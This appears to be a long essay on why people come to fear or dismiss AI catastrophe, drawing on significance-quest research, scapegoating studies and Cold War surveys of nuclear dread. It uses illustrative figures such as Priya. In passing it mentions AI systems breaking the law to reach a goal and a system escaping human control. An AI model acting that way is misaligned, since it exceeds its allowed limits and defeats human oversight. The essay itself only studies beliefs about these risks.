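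A hero must also act while others fail to see the danger. The AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng wrote in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that fear of AI allows people to "play savior," like a legislator who promises to protect voters from a threat her colleagues callously ignore. Ivanov compared himself to a man whose house is on fire, who would be crazy to watch YouTube instead of putting it out. Knowing what others don't can be attractive too. According to Maryland Today's *UMD Psychology Researcher’s New Book Explains Why People Turn to Conspiracy Theories*, the psychologist Arie Kruglanski and the journalist Dan Raviv argue that people whose sense of significance is threatened often turn to conspiracy theories that make them feel "in the know." If belonging to an enlightened few draws people to AI risk, the attraction should be fading, because polls suggest that most people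 in several Western countries now see at least a moderate risk.

Campaigning also gives people company. Andreessen claims that concern about AI risk has become a cult, and notes that cults can give alienated people a home. Ivanov admitted to some "tribalism," by which he meant wanting to belong to a group of good people. People outside the group can lose respect for someone who holds the same belief. Meindertsma said more people than ever thought he was a lunatic. Ivanov felt tempted to tell outsiders that AI might become a threat in ten years, though he thought it might be two.

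Finally, vague dread may be easier to bear once a person can name its cause. Dana worries about her rent, her knee and the school budget, and she might feel better if one large danger seemed to explain why everything feels wrong. Meindertsma described working against AI risk as one way of coping with it, along with denying the danger and deciding that machines *should* replace us. Ivanov said he wanted to gain some agency.

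Andreessen and Ng also list financial motives, such as salaries for safety researchers and regulations that burden competitors. These motives may be real, but they aren't emotional, and someone can profit from a warning without believing it. Ng cautions that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he usually argues about what a policy would do instead of why someone supports it.

### The quest for significance

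*Significance-Quest Theory* (Kruglanski, Molinario and colleagues, 2022) defines the quest for significance as a need for social worth, which people usually satisfy by living up to values they share with others who matter to them. Failure, humiliation or rejection can activate the need, and so can a chance to do something admirable. People learn from a *narrative* which actions would earn them respect, and they get that respect from a *network* of people who accept the narrative. Suppose that within a few weeks Priya lost her job at a publisher, heard that almost nobody was trying to prevent human extinction, and met campaigners who were grateful for her help. Losing the job would activate the need, what she heard about extinction would be the narrative, and the campaigners would be the network.

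Much of the evidence comes from research on violent extremism. Among detained members of a Sri Lankan terrorist organization, those who felt less significant supported armed struggle more strongly. Suspected militants in a Philippine jail who felt less significant were more committed to fundamentalist religious values. These are correlations, and they may not hold for people who have never joined an armed group. Experiments provide some support for a causal effect. American students who recalled being humiliated then endorsed their own political views more strongly, whether Democrats or Republicans.

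Studies of peaceful activists are more relevant to Priya. In six studies that included labor, feminist and environmental activists, people who thought a cause was more important were more willing to act for it, partly because acting made them feel significant. Polish environmentalists who camped in a forest and chained themselves to logging machines reported more pride and meaning than others who attended demonstrations or gave money. So Priya's campaign probably makes her feel significant. But that feeling may depend on her already believing in the cause, in which case it can't have first convinced her.

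Other experiments suggest that people seeking significance adopt whatever values their network holds. In one, researchers frustrated some Dutch participants by preventing them from reaching a goal, and these participants were most willing to volunteer for refugees if their friends and family valued volunteering. In another, frustrated Americans became more supportive of military intervention in Syria if they had read that college-educated Americans supported it, and less supportive if they had read that college-educated Americans opposed it. By this logic, an unemployed graduate whose friends all work at AI start-ups should become more enthusiastic about AI. So the need for significance can't explain why people fear AI unless we also know who they spend time with.

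These results are also only indirectly relevant to p(doom). Most of the studies measured commitment, sacrifice or support for violence, which can all increase while a person's estimate of a risk stays the same. One survey of white people in New Zealand and the United States came closer by measuring a judgment of fact, about what motivated two mass shootings by avowed white supremacists. Respondents who felt disempowered were less sure that the gunmen had acted out of hatred or prejudice, though this result is again a correlation.

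The theory is so broad that it is hard to test. Kruglanski and colleagues treat achievement, belonging and even the fear of death as forms of the same need. They also cite terror management experiments, whose central finding has replicated poorly. If almost any motive counts as a quest for significance, the theory applies to Priya, Andreessen and Dana's head teacher alike.

Even within research on extremism, the need for significance may not be among the strongest predictors. In *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries and 80 imprisoned jihadists in Spain. They compared the 12 factors that an earlier review had most strongly linked to willingness to use violence for an ideology, and the quest for significance wasn't one of them. In the general population, three factors remained robustly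 linked to that willingness when they considered all 12 together: finding justifications for violence, an obsessive passion for the cause, and feeling that one's group suffers discrimination. This doesn't refute Kruglanski's theory, because discrimination can make people feel insignificant. The need for significance may also work indirectly. *Significance loss brings to extreme self-care related behaviors* discusses evidence that this need leads to extremism partly through obsessive passion, and that amateur athletes who want to feel significant are more prone to doping.

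Kruglanski and colleagues emphasize that the same need can lead one person to atrocities and another to compassion, and that this doesn't make the two morally equal. Comparing Priya with a militant is not evidence of whether she is dangerous.

### One enemy instead of many dangers

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that naming a danger brings relief. Ernest Becker, whose later book inspired terror management theory, suggested in *Angel in Armor* (1969) that people exaggerate their enemies' power because a single strong enemy is less frightening than many dangers they cannot control. Pacific Standard's *The Comforting Notion of an All-Powerful Enemy* explains that people can define an enemy, study it and perhaps defeat it.

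*An Existential Function of Enemyship* (Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild, 2010) reports four studies that tested this. People who generally felt little control over their lives attributed more influence to a personal enemy after a reminder of outside hazards. In another study, threatening people's sense of control strengthened their belief that a political enemy was conspiring. People were especially likely to blame an enemy for events in their lives when society seemed disordered. In the last study, participants whose sense of control was threatened felt more in control and saw less danger in the outside world when they thought about an enemy with ambiguous power.

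This last result makes it hard to say how having an enemy would change Priya's p(doom). Suppose she blames a handful of AI executives. If she exaggerates their power, a catastrophe may seem more likely to her. But if having an enemy makes her feel more in control, she may also become more confident that people can prevent a catastrophe. A superintelligent machine would be an even stranger source of comfort than the executives, because governments can regulate executives, while the people who fear such a machine most think nobody could defeat it once it existed.

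Related work looks at blame for disasters without an obvious culprit. Rothschild, Landau and colleagues propose in *A Dual-Motive Model of Scapegoating* that people blame someone excessively either to reduce their own guilt or to get a clear explanation that restores their sense of control. They report support for both motives from three studies on environmental harm. An AI engineer who calls her competitors reckless could have either motive, but she could also be right. Motro and Sullivan argue in *Could two negative emotions be a positive?* that anger at the enemy matters as well as the explanation the enemy provides. None of this research was about AI, and experimenters working on compensatory control have often struggled to change people's sense of control at all.

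### Whether sounding the alarm lets the feeling out

Another explanation for why people warn about AI is catharsis, the idea that expressing a strong feeling gets rid of it. A protester, for example, may come home from shouting outside an AI company's office and say she needed that.

For anger, the evidence is against this. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (2024) combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Activities that calm the body, such as deep breathing and meditation, reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations. Activities that raise arousal, such as hitting a bag, jogging or cycling, had almost no effect on average (0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from a reduction of 0.13 to an increase of 0.09). Results for these activities varied a lot, so some may help and others may make people angrier.

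Shouting at a protest therefore probably doesn't reduce Priya's anger, though she could still go because she expects it to. The review provides little evidence against the idea that naming a feeling brings relief, since hitting a bag is very different from realizing what has been bothering you, and the review measured anger and aggression rather than dread. A protest may also comfort Priya because her friends are there, which would be belonging rather than catharsis.

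### The comparison with apocalyptic religion

Andreessen calls the AI risk movement a "millenarian apocalypse cult." He copies a definition of millenarianism from Wikipedia and fills in the AI equivalent of each part. In his version, believers expect a complete transformation of society (the arrival of AI), which only dramatic events such as bans and airstrikes on data centers can change. A devout few bring about that change or survive it, and then see a purified world in which others at least acknowledge that the believers were right.

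Geraci developed the comparison with apocalyptic religion in the most detail, but applied it to AI enthusiasts rather than to people worried about AI risk. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings into purified bodies that can live there. Geraci finds all three in popular science books on robotics and AI, and describes the enthusiasts as frustrated by the limits of the body. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) discusses the belief that people will "upload" their minds into machines. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes a techno-utopian dream in which technology repairs a broken world and frees the mind from the mortal body.

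Geraci's description fits someone who hopes to upload her mind better than it fits Priya. Priya expects that if AI goes wrong, everyone will die, including the people who warned about it, leaving no purified world for them to enjoy. Andreessen makes his definition fit by treating a ban on AI as paradise, but a ban would leave Priya with roughly the world she has now. The comparison works better for people who expect either extinction or, if researchers solve the safety problems, centuries of life, because their view includes both a final catastrophe and a heaven.

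Similar ideas can come from a shared history without serving the same emotional need. *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, an extract from Geraci's later work published in ThePrint, traces technology's promise of salvation to Christian theology. That history may explain why both sides use such dramatic images, but it doesn't show that Priya, who may never have gone to church and may have read only technical reports, meets the same need through her belief as a medieval Christian did through his.

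People who compare concern about AI risk to a cult often add that failed predictions will only make believers more certain. The classic source for this claim is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife. Martin said aliens had told her that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. When neither came, according to the book, the followers kept their faith and began to recruit others.

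Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly unsealed documents to argue that almost the opposite happened. The group had sought converts well before December. Afterwards, Martin recanted and the group dissolved. The researchers had also interfered with the group. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax. Kelly also points to studies of other groups that didn't fit the book's account. One Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm after its prediction failed, and Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after theirs did.

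Two influential reviews, by J. Gordon Melton and Lorne Dawson, concluded that religious groups often survive failed prophecies. Kelly replies that researchers looking back can find surviving groups more easily than dead ones, and that some of the groups those reviews counted as survivors had collapsed. Other scholars may dispute Kelly's reading of the archives, but critics can no longer safely assume that people who fear AI will become more fanatical if the danger fails to appear.

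Ng's explanation for stubbornness is milder. He says he has seen people make modest warnings, receive attention or praise, and become more alarmist. After a few steps, he says, they feel obliged to stay consistent with their earlier statements. Ivanov warned only that everyone *might* die within two years, so the fact that we are still alive in late 2026 doesn't prove him wrong, but it should make him somewhat less confident in very short forecasts. The same applies to an enthusiast who has promised every year since 2023 that cancer would be cured within two years.

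### The rewards of building AI

Dana's brother-in-law, who runs an AI start-up, can get everything from his work that Priya gets from hers.

| Reward | Priya, who campaigns against superhuman AI | The brother-in-law, who builds AI |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | Her petition might help save everyone | His product might change history |
| Heroism | She acts while others ignore the danger | He persists while timid people try to stop him |
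| Belonging | Fellow campaigners | Colleagues, investors and other founders |
| Relief | Reckless companies explain her dread, and the law can restrain them | Illness and decline become engineering problems, and regulators explain any delay |

Andreessen uses this language in his essay when he calls the spread of AI a "moral obligation" to ourselves, our children and our future. He says AI may be the most important thing civilization has ever created. He also describes an enemy, "a small and isolated coterie of partisan social engineers" who want to control what AI may say. If talk of saving the world suggests a need for significance in Priya, it suggests the same need in Andreessen. His firm invests in technology companies, so his rule that readers should discount the opinions of paid "doomers" would apply to him too.

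This doesn't show that Andreessen believes in AI because it makes him feel important. He gives economic reasons for his view, and he would probably describe AI in grand terms even if he had reached his view by careful study. Priya probably would too, because nobody can say modestly that humanity might go extinct.

### Distress and disappointed hopes

For many people who believe in AI catastrophe, the belief does not look rewarding. Meindertsma had thought about AI safety for about seven years without feeling scared. After GPT-4 came out, he pictured how things could go wrong in his own life, and for about two months he cried every few days. Ivanov had panic attacks after reading a conversation with LaMDA, a Google chatbot. Some of his clients were afraid for their children, and others feared that AI would make them suffer forever. One client was too anxious to do their job, and because they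 felt the job was very important, this made them still more anxious.

These accounts come from two campaigners for caution and a therapist's clients, so they can't show how common distress or burnout is among people who work on AI risk. Ivanov acknowledged his sample was small and biased, and he thought depression and beliefs about doom probably reinforce each other.

Distress also doesn't rule out a reward. People train for marathons and raise children despite the hardship because they find these things meaningful, and the Polish activists who did the most demanding things felt the most significant. But a critic can't treat both Priya's happiness and her misery as evidence that she campaigns for emotional rewards. The timing of events is a better guide. Meindertsma believed in the danger for years before he felt afraid, and he did little about it until he was. That is hard to explain if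 he adopted the belief to feel heroic. He also finds his regular job more fun than campaigning, which he says he continues out of a sense of responsibility. However, he runs a software company that he expects AI to make useless. On Kruglanski's theory, the prospect of losing his business could activate a need for significance, which could help explain why he became an activist when he did.

Many people who now worry about AI also had to give up their hopes for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute in 2000 to speed up the development of AI and only later became known for warning against it. Bengio, by his own account, had wanted to feel good about his work. Someone who once expected AI to end disease has a strong reason to want the arguments that AI is safe to be right. A need for significance can't easily explain why such a person changed sides, because building AI had already met that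 need.

### Why people believe, stay and join

The question "Why does Priya believe this?" can be about what first convinced her, what keeps her convinced, or why she joined a campaign instead of worrying at home. The rewards might explain one of these and have nothing to do with the others.

The desire for meaning and heroic purpose is probably most useful for explaining why people join the field. Ivanov became alarmed after reading about a chatbot, but he said he chose to work on AI safety because it was fun, it offered career opportunities, and he liked being among smart people. Many people think AI is dangerous and do nothing about it, so those who act may well have different needs from those who don't.

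A strong need for significance could be common among people who work in AI safety even if it has no effect on beliefs about AI risk. Suppose 1,000 people have read the arguments and put the risk at 10%. Of these, 200 have a strong need for significance, the same proportion as in the population, and the need did not affect their estimates. If 30% of these 200 take jobs in AI safety, along with 5% of the other 800, the field will have 60 people with a strong need and 40 without. A psychologist who tested them would find the need three times as common as in the population, and might wrongly conclude that it causes people to fear AI.

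Rewards could also keep people convinced. After two years, Priya's friends are all campaigners and her neighbors know her as the woman who worries about AI. If she came to think the risk was 1%, she would have to tell them. Dana's brother-in-law would have a similar conversation with his investors if he came to think it was 30%. A record of what each person believed before joining would help show whether the rewards had affected their estimates. If Priya said 15% then and says 15% now, the campaign hasn't raised her estimate, though it may have stopped her from lowering it.

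Rewards are least convincing as an explanation of what first persuades people, because newcomers have no friends in the movement and no reputation to protect. Loneliness might still make them receptive. That would fit the link Guingrich and Graziano found between loneliness and gloomier views of AI, although survey respondents don't gain friends by agreeing with a gloomy statement.

None of the surveys of AI risk discussed so far compared people's need for meaning or significance with their p(doom). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about safety may have persuaded the others, but they may also have read more about it because they were already worried, or picked up their colleagues' views after joining the field.

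Kruglanski and colleagues describe a six-item questionnaire that researchers could use, with statements such as "I wish other people thought I were significant." However, a simple correlation between the answers and p(doom) would be hard to interpret, because people who score high also tend to be more depressed and less satisfied with their lives, and that gloom might explain any link.

An experiment could test whether a wish to matter changes people's beliefs about AI risk or only their willingness to work on it. Bookkeepers and illustrators would read the same article about the danger of AI, with one of two endings. A random half of each group would read that the field urgently needs bookkeepers, and the other half that it urgently needs illustrators. Which occupation the field needs has almost no bearing on whether AI will kill everyone, so if people gave a higher p(doom) when the article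 asked for their own occupation, a wish to matter would be the likely reason. If they became more willing to volunteer but their estimates stayed the same, the appeal would have affected only their choice of work. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with an article about AI's benefits that ends with a start-up looking for bookkeepers or illustrators.

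## How people responded to the nuclear threat

People who grew up during the Cold War have already lived with the possibility of man-made extinction. For more than forty years, pollsters and psychologists asked them what they expected, how they felt and what they did about it. Their answers are the best record of how ordinary people respond to such a danger, but the record has gaps. *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* notes that until the early 1960s pollsters often asked Americans whether they expected war, but almost stopped after 1963. Research picked up again in the 1980s and had died down by the 1990s, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap*. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found only 256 suitable articles from after the Cold War, although nine countries still have about 12,300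 nuclear weapons.

### Expecting to die and carrying on

*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies, mostly surveys of American adults. On average, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three in a Pittsburgh survey and one in two in a Chicago survey. For someone with 40 years left, a one-in-three chance is about 1% a year. Few expected to survive such a war, and the share who rated their own chances of survival as poor rose from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% in 1983.

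Most people seldom worried about nuclear war. About 77% supported a freeze on nuclear weapons by both sides, but hardly anyone wrote to a politician, gave money, joined a group or signed a petition. Fiske compares the average American to her friend who had a one-in-three chance of dying of cancer, rarely thought about it, and went on with her normal life. Some people called the friend brave, and others said she was denying reality.

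Americans who tell pollsters that AI is likely to destroy humanity and then go to work as usual are therefore behaving much as their parents did under the nuclear threat. Finding the technology useful can't explain why their parents carried on as usual, since they had no use for warheads.

Fiske attributes people's inaction to more ordinary causes than denial. Most people do little about any political issue beyond voting, and few thought they could do anything to prevent a nuclear war. In a later review, *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), she warns psychologists against insisting that people should treat this issue differently from other political issues. She also warns them about false consensus, the tendency to assume that other people share one's own attitudes. A psychologist who feels that nuclear war is urgent may conclude that everyone else must feel the same and be suppressing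 it.

Whether it was reasonable to do nothing depends on what a person cared about. Suppose a million campaigners together lowered the chance of a war that would have killed every American by one percentage point. Each campaigner would have lowered it by one in 100 million, far too little to matter to someone who cared only about her own survival. But the United States had about 240 million people, so each campaigner would have saved 2.4 lives on average, enough to justify many evenings of stuffing envelopes. Nobody knows whether campaigning lowered the chance of war by one percentage point or not at all. Fiske notes that some analysts thought public opinion rarely influenced foreign policy.

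### What a frightening film changed

In November 1983, American television showed *The Day After*, a drama about the aftermath of a nuclear war. Dozens of researchers questioned people about it, many both before and after the broadcast. Fiske reports that viewers thought about nuclear war more often and became gloomier about food, medical care and their own chances of survival, and some felt more worried. People who hadn't watched it also thought about nuclear war more and felt more hopeless, probably because the film received so much news coverage. The extra attention faded within weeks.

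The film had almost no effect on how likely people thought nuclear war was, or on their views about arms control. This is some evidence that dread alone doesn't raise estimates of probability. In terms of expected harm, the film seems to have raised people's estimates of *D*, the badness of the catastrophe, but not of *p*, its probability. This is probably because it showed what would happen after the missiles landed and gave viewers little reason to think that anyone would launch them. Many articles about AI risk describe the disaster and also argue that it is likely, so they may raise both estimates.

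People telephoned antinuclear groups after the broadcast, mostly to ask for information. There was no flood of letters to Congress or calls to the White House.

### Asking children about the future

Some of the most influential claims about nuclear fear came from studies of children. In 1962 and early 1963, the psychologist Sibylle Escalona and her colleagues questioned children in and around New York City. *Children's responses to the nuclear war threat* (Escalona, 1964) reports answers from 311 of them, aged 10 to 17. The questionnaire did not mention war. It asked, for example, how the world might be different in about ten years and what the children would wish for. One child's entire forecast was "We be dead." Many wrote about robots and trips to the moon, but 70% brought up war or peace.

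Milton Schwebel conducted a separate survey in the same period, after the Berlin crisis of 1961. According to The Harvard Crimson (1984), he and Escalona both found that children were afraid of nuclear war and that many expected the bomb to go off.

The psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack later surveyed 1,143 students, mostly adolescents, in Boston, Los Angeles and Baltimore from 1978 to 1980. Unlike Escalona, they asked directly about the danger. For example, they asked "What does the word nuclear bring to mind?" and how the threat of nuclear war had affected the student. Most students were concerned about at least some aspect of the threat, and some were afraid. Beardslee acknowledges in *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (1986) that he and Mack had not sampled students systematically. Their questionnaire also covered only nuclear issues, so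 students could tell what the researchers were interested in.

A student who had never thought about nuclear war might well sound troubled after a page of questions about it. Beardslee describes several later studies that dealt with this by asking about other things too:

| Who answered | What researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6,851 Finns aged 12–18 | To name their three main fears, in a survey about health | 81% named war |
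| Over 1,000 students in Toronto, 1984 | To name their three greatest worries | 51% named war and peace |
| 913 Californians aged 11–19, 1983 | To rate 20 possible worries | 58% were worried or very worried about nuclear war, which came third |
| 356 students in the Chicago area, 1983–84 | What problems the world faced | About 20% raised nuclear war or nuclear energy |

The Finnish and Canadian results show that leading questions can't account for all of the fear, since nobody had suggested war as an answer. But the Chicago figure is about a third of the Californian one, and some of that gap must come from the difference between ticking "worried" beside an item on a list and thinking of it unprompted.

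The best evidence of change comes from Jerald Bachman and his colleagues, who surveyed more than 16,000 American high school seniors every year. Between 1976 and 1982, the share of boys who said they often worried about the chance of nuclear war rose from 7% to 31%, and girls showed a similar change. The wording of the questions stayed the same, so it can't explain the rise. Over the same years, the share of boys who thought that "nuclear or biological annihilation" would probably be humanity's fate within their lifetimes rose from 23% to 35%.

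Worry more than quadrupled, while the expectation of annihilation grew by about half. According to Powell's master's thesis, Bachman and Greg Diamond later argued that researchers had been combining two different things under the term "nuclear anxiety." They called frequent worry about nuclear war "nuclear concern" and the belief that annihilation was coming "nuclear despair," and found that the two produced different patterns of answers. Measuring worry about AI in a survey and calling it p(doom) confuses worry with expectation in the same way.

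None of these studies showed that the fear harmed children. Escalona was convinced that it had a "corrosive and malignant influence" on their development, but her questionnaire couldn't test that. *The Scandal of Peace Education*, a hostile article in *Commentary*, quotes Mack as saying that recent studies had demonstrated a "significantly adverse impact" on young people's emotional lives. But Beardslee, who had worked with Mack, wrote that no study had yet demonstrated any serious psychopathological effects.

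### Robert Coles and the question of class

The best-known critic of this research was Robert Coles, a Harvard psychiatrist. He told an audience at Los Alamos in 1984 that researchers and reporters were interviewing children right after they had watched dramas about nuclear war, and believing them when they said they were frightened. According to the Crimson, Coles himself interviewed about 100 children 25 to 30 times each, and another 200 about five times each. Black children in Roxbury, a poor part of Boston, talked to him about drugs, alcohol and a future without work. According to Beardslee, Coles concluded that deep concern about nuclear war was largely confined to young people with upper-class parents who were involved in the antinuclear movement.

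Beardslee objects that Coles's report didn't explain how he chose the children or the interviews he described. The national surveys also seem to contradict Coles. In 1982, high school seniors who didn't plan to go to college were more pessimistic than those who did, and 46% of black seniors expected annihilation, compared with 34% of white seniors.

Escalona's results suggest how both could be right. The share of the children she studied who brought up war rose steadily with class, from 39% in the poorest groups (leaving out one unusually pessimistic group from Harlem) to 100% among upper-middle-class children at private schools. But the poor children who mentioned war were at least as pessimistic about it as the others. She thought that poverty, school grades and gangs left poor children less room to think about more distant dangers. A boy in Roxbury might never have raised the subject with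 Coles and still have ticked "agree" on a survey question about whether annihilation was coming. He might also have ticked it because he expected most things to end badly.

Coles suspected that politics had distorted the research, and many of the researchers were open about their political views. Escalona wrote that studying the psychology of the threat was trivial beside preventing a war, and compared it to reassuring children in a burning house instead of putting out the fire. Her percentages may still be right, but the researchers' politics are a reason to prefer surveys like Bachman's and the Finnish one, which covered many subjects besides nuclear war and so gave the researchers' hopes less chance to affect the answers.

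### What activists believed

A small minority did act. In 1983, Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared antinuclear activists with survivalists, people who prepared for nuclear war by building shelters and storing food. Fiske's account of their work and of later studies gives roughly this picture:

| | Can citizens prevent nuclear war? | Could they survive one? | Worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | No | No | Seldom |
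| Antinuclear activists | Yes | No | Sometimes more than most people |
| Survivalists | No | Yes | Little, although they thought war fairly likely |

Activists differed most clearly from other people who dreaded nuclear war in their sense of political efficacy, the belief that one's political actions can make a difference. They also thought about nuclear war far more often, for several minutes a day, and had friends and relatives who supported their activism. Their attitudes toward the weapons were only somewhat stronger than the average person's. Findings were mixed on whether activists thought war was more likely than other people did.

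The survivalists expected a war but weren't worried, apparently because they expected to live through it. This is evidence that people don't always worry in proportion to the danger they see. *The possibility of nuclear war*, a questionnaire study of 116 adults, likewise suggests that people's feelings depended both on how likely they thought war was and on whether they thought citizens could do anything about the danger.

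Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *WHY DOESNT EVERYONE WORK TO PREVENT NUCLEAR-WAR*, argued that most people did not act because they felt that individual action didn't matter, and that teaching them about the danger would achieve little unless they also came to feel effective. The evidence linking activism to feeling effective is mostly correlational, and people may come to feel effective because they have joined a campaign and won something. In an experiment in a University of Connecticut dissertation, *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, frightening material made women more active on nuclear arms and men less active, which gives some reason for caution about relying on fear.

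If the same holds for AI, Priya and a neighbor who never campaigns may give the same p(doom). The neighbor may just think petitions don't work. Most Americans in Coleman and colleagues' survey said *humanity* could reduce the risk of extinction, but a person can believe that and still see no point in writing to her senator.

### Denial and despair

Many clinicians thought efficacy was too shallow an explanation. In *Indefensible Weapons* (1982), Robert Jay Lifton and the international lawyer Richard Falk argued that people had numbed themselves to the danger and taken refuge in illusions, such as the belief that leaders could limit a nuclear war or that civil defense could protect them. They also described "nuclearism," in which people looked to the weapons that threatened them for safety and even salvation. On this account, people could be calm because they weren't facing reality or because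 they were devoted to the weapons.

Joanna Macy, a scholar of Buddhism and an antinuclear activist, based her despair workshops on a similar idea. She began running them in the late 1970s and described them in *Despair and Personal Power in the Nuclear Age* (1983). She thought people suppressed their anguish about the world because they feared it would overwhelm them or make them look morbid, and that suppressing it used up the energy they needed to act. Participants talked about their dread in a group, learned to see it as a sign of how much they cared about other people, and then planned what to do. Macy compared this to the way mourners have to work through grief.

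Supporters of these theories relied heavily on clinical interviews and personal accounts. Fiske points out that the people with vivid nightmares of nuclear war were often artists, prominent activists, or patients who had sought out a therapist known for peace activism. Nobody had conducted in-depth interviews with a representative sample, so it was unclear whether such nightmares were common or limited to these groups. No controlled trial from the period seems to have compared Macy's workshops with an alternative such as an evening of ordinary campaigning. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the workshops moved people to act, because those who sign up for a despair workshop are already worried and probably close to acting.

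Some surveys of young people fit the idea that suppressed fear is harmful. In Toronto, students who feared nuclear war almost every day also thought they had more influence over politics, while those who reported no fear expressed the most helplessness and the least interest in planning their futures. In California, the most worried respondents scored higher on self-esteem and were more hopeful that people could prevent a war. Lifton and Macy would say that the helpless students had suppressed a fear they couldn't bear. But students who think they can't affect something also have less reason to dwell on it, so Fiske's account predicts the same results.

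Later researchers tried to measure denial directly. *Nuclear Fears and Concerns among College Students* (Rabow, Hernandez and Newcombe, 1990) surveyed 288 students in the United States, Britain and Sweden and found that women scored higher than men on concern and lower on denial. But it is hard to tell from a questionnaire, as it is in therapy, whether a man who says nuclear war doesn't trouble him is hiding his fear or has none.

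Coles objected to the idea of denial, which he thought treated calm people as psychologically primitive. The Crimson put his point more bluntly, saying that under this theory you are either terrified by nuclear nightmares or blocking out reality, which leaves no room for disagreement. Even some campaigners doubted that more horror would help. *Scared stiff* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986) accepted that people were numb but blamed activists' own "bombing run" tactics for numbing many of them, and recommended anger, love, hope and action instead.

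### How far the comparison with AI goes

People knew that a nuclear weapon could destroy a city, because two had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Experts still disagreed about how many people would survive a large war and whether leaders would ever start one. With AI, people also disagree about whether a dangerous system is possible, so a person's calm is even weaker evidence of denial than it was during the Cold War.

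Nuclear weapons also gave ordinary citizens no benefit beyond whatever safety deterrence provided and, in some towns, jobs. AI helps people with their work and may one day cure their diseases. People can therefore have motives for being unconcerned about AI that were nearly absent during the Cold War, such as hope for a cure or reluctance to give up a useful tool. But people who use AI every day also see its abilities and mistakes for themselves, whereas almost nobody had any experience of nuclear weapons.

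Governments owned the bombs, so protesters had a clear target for their demands, and a treaty between two governments could deliver most of what they wanted. Private companies in several countries develop AI and compete to sell it. This may make citizens feel even less effective, since if one company stops, another can continue the work. But customers can cancel subscriptions and engineers can resign, as Coxon did, while missile crews had fewer options. The efficacy research suggests that people's beliefs about these options may affect whether they act on AI more than their beliefs about the danger, though nobody seems to have tested this.

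Nuclear deterrence also relied on fear, since it was supposed to work by making leaders afraid to attack. Fear may not serve the same purpose with AI. If the danger from AI is that a system escapes human control, frightening people can help only by making them more careful beforehand.

### Why the absence of war settles so little

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Skeptics of AI risk can say this shows that the people who expected to die in a nuclear war were wrong, while campaigners on AI risk can say that frightened people made the world safer.

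Take the claim that the fear was excessive. Suppose that in 1986 someone thought it equally likely that the chance of nuclear war over the next 40 years was one in three, as people in Pittsburgh had said, or one in a hundred. She then saw 40 years without a war. The probability of that was 67% on the first view and 99% on the second, so she should now give the first view a probability of

0.67 / (0.67 + 0.99) ≈ 0.40.

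It started at 0.50, so four decades of peace should have moved her only a little.

The claim that fear prevented a war is just as hard to check. If protest lowered the chance of war from 40% to 33%, peace was more likely than war either way. Fear also led people to do things other than protest. *From Activism to Apathy* describes how, after President Kennedy gave an alarming speech about nuclear war and civil defense in 1961, his administration answered a flood of panicky requests by distributing 35 million copies of a booklet. A family that dug a shelter may have been no safer, and may have worried less about preventing war.

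Historians can learn more from particular decisions than from the number of years without a war. They can ask, for instance, whether Kennedy would have signed the partial test ban treaty in 1963 if the public had been calm, and look for the answer in what he and his advisers wrote at the time.

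## Whether an emotional origin counts against a belief

Suppose psychologists proved that Priya fears AI because campaigning makes her feel important, and that Dana's brother-in-law dismisses the danger because he wants his start-up to succeed. Each would probably treat the finding about the other as a reason to stop listening. Some philosophers call this "psychologizing." In *In Defense of Psychologizing*, Worsnip (2026) describes it as claiming that the reasons someone sincerely gives for her belief don't explain why she holds it, and offering another cause to cast doubt on the belief.

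Spelled out, the debunking argument looks like this:

1. An emotion caused the belief.
2. That emotion would have caused the belief whether or not the belief was true.
3. Therefore, the person should be less confident in it.

Priya puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15%, and the brother-in-law puts it at 1%. Someone could use the argument against either of them.

### Whether an emotion caused the belief

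A cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example that he believes a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief. Similarly, if Priya believes AI is dangerous because she read about systems breaking the law to reach a goal, pointing out that cause doesn't discredit her belief.

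Nobody can directly observe whether a wish also helped produce a belief, but if the belief suits the person very well, that is some evidence that it did. In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, Worsnip imagines a billionaire who sincerely concludes that income tax is theft. If he had reasoned without bias, it would be quite a coincidence that he reached the view that saves him the most money. The more of his beliefs are convenient in this way, the less plausible it is that they are all coincidences.

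Worsnip distinguishes between wanting something to be true and wanting to believe it. The brother-in-law has both wishes, since he will get rich if AI is safe and sleep better if he thinks it is. Priya doesn't want AI to kill her, but she too may have a motive for believing that it could, because her friends and her sense of purpose depend on that belief.

Emotion may also explain only part of an estimate. If Priya would have said 12% without the campaign, the campaign accounts for only three percentage points of her 15% estimate.

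### Whether the emotion would have caused it anyway

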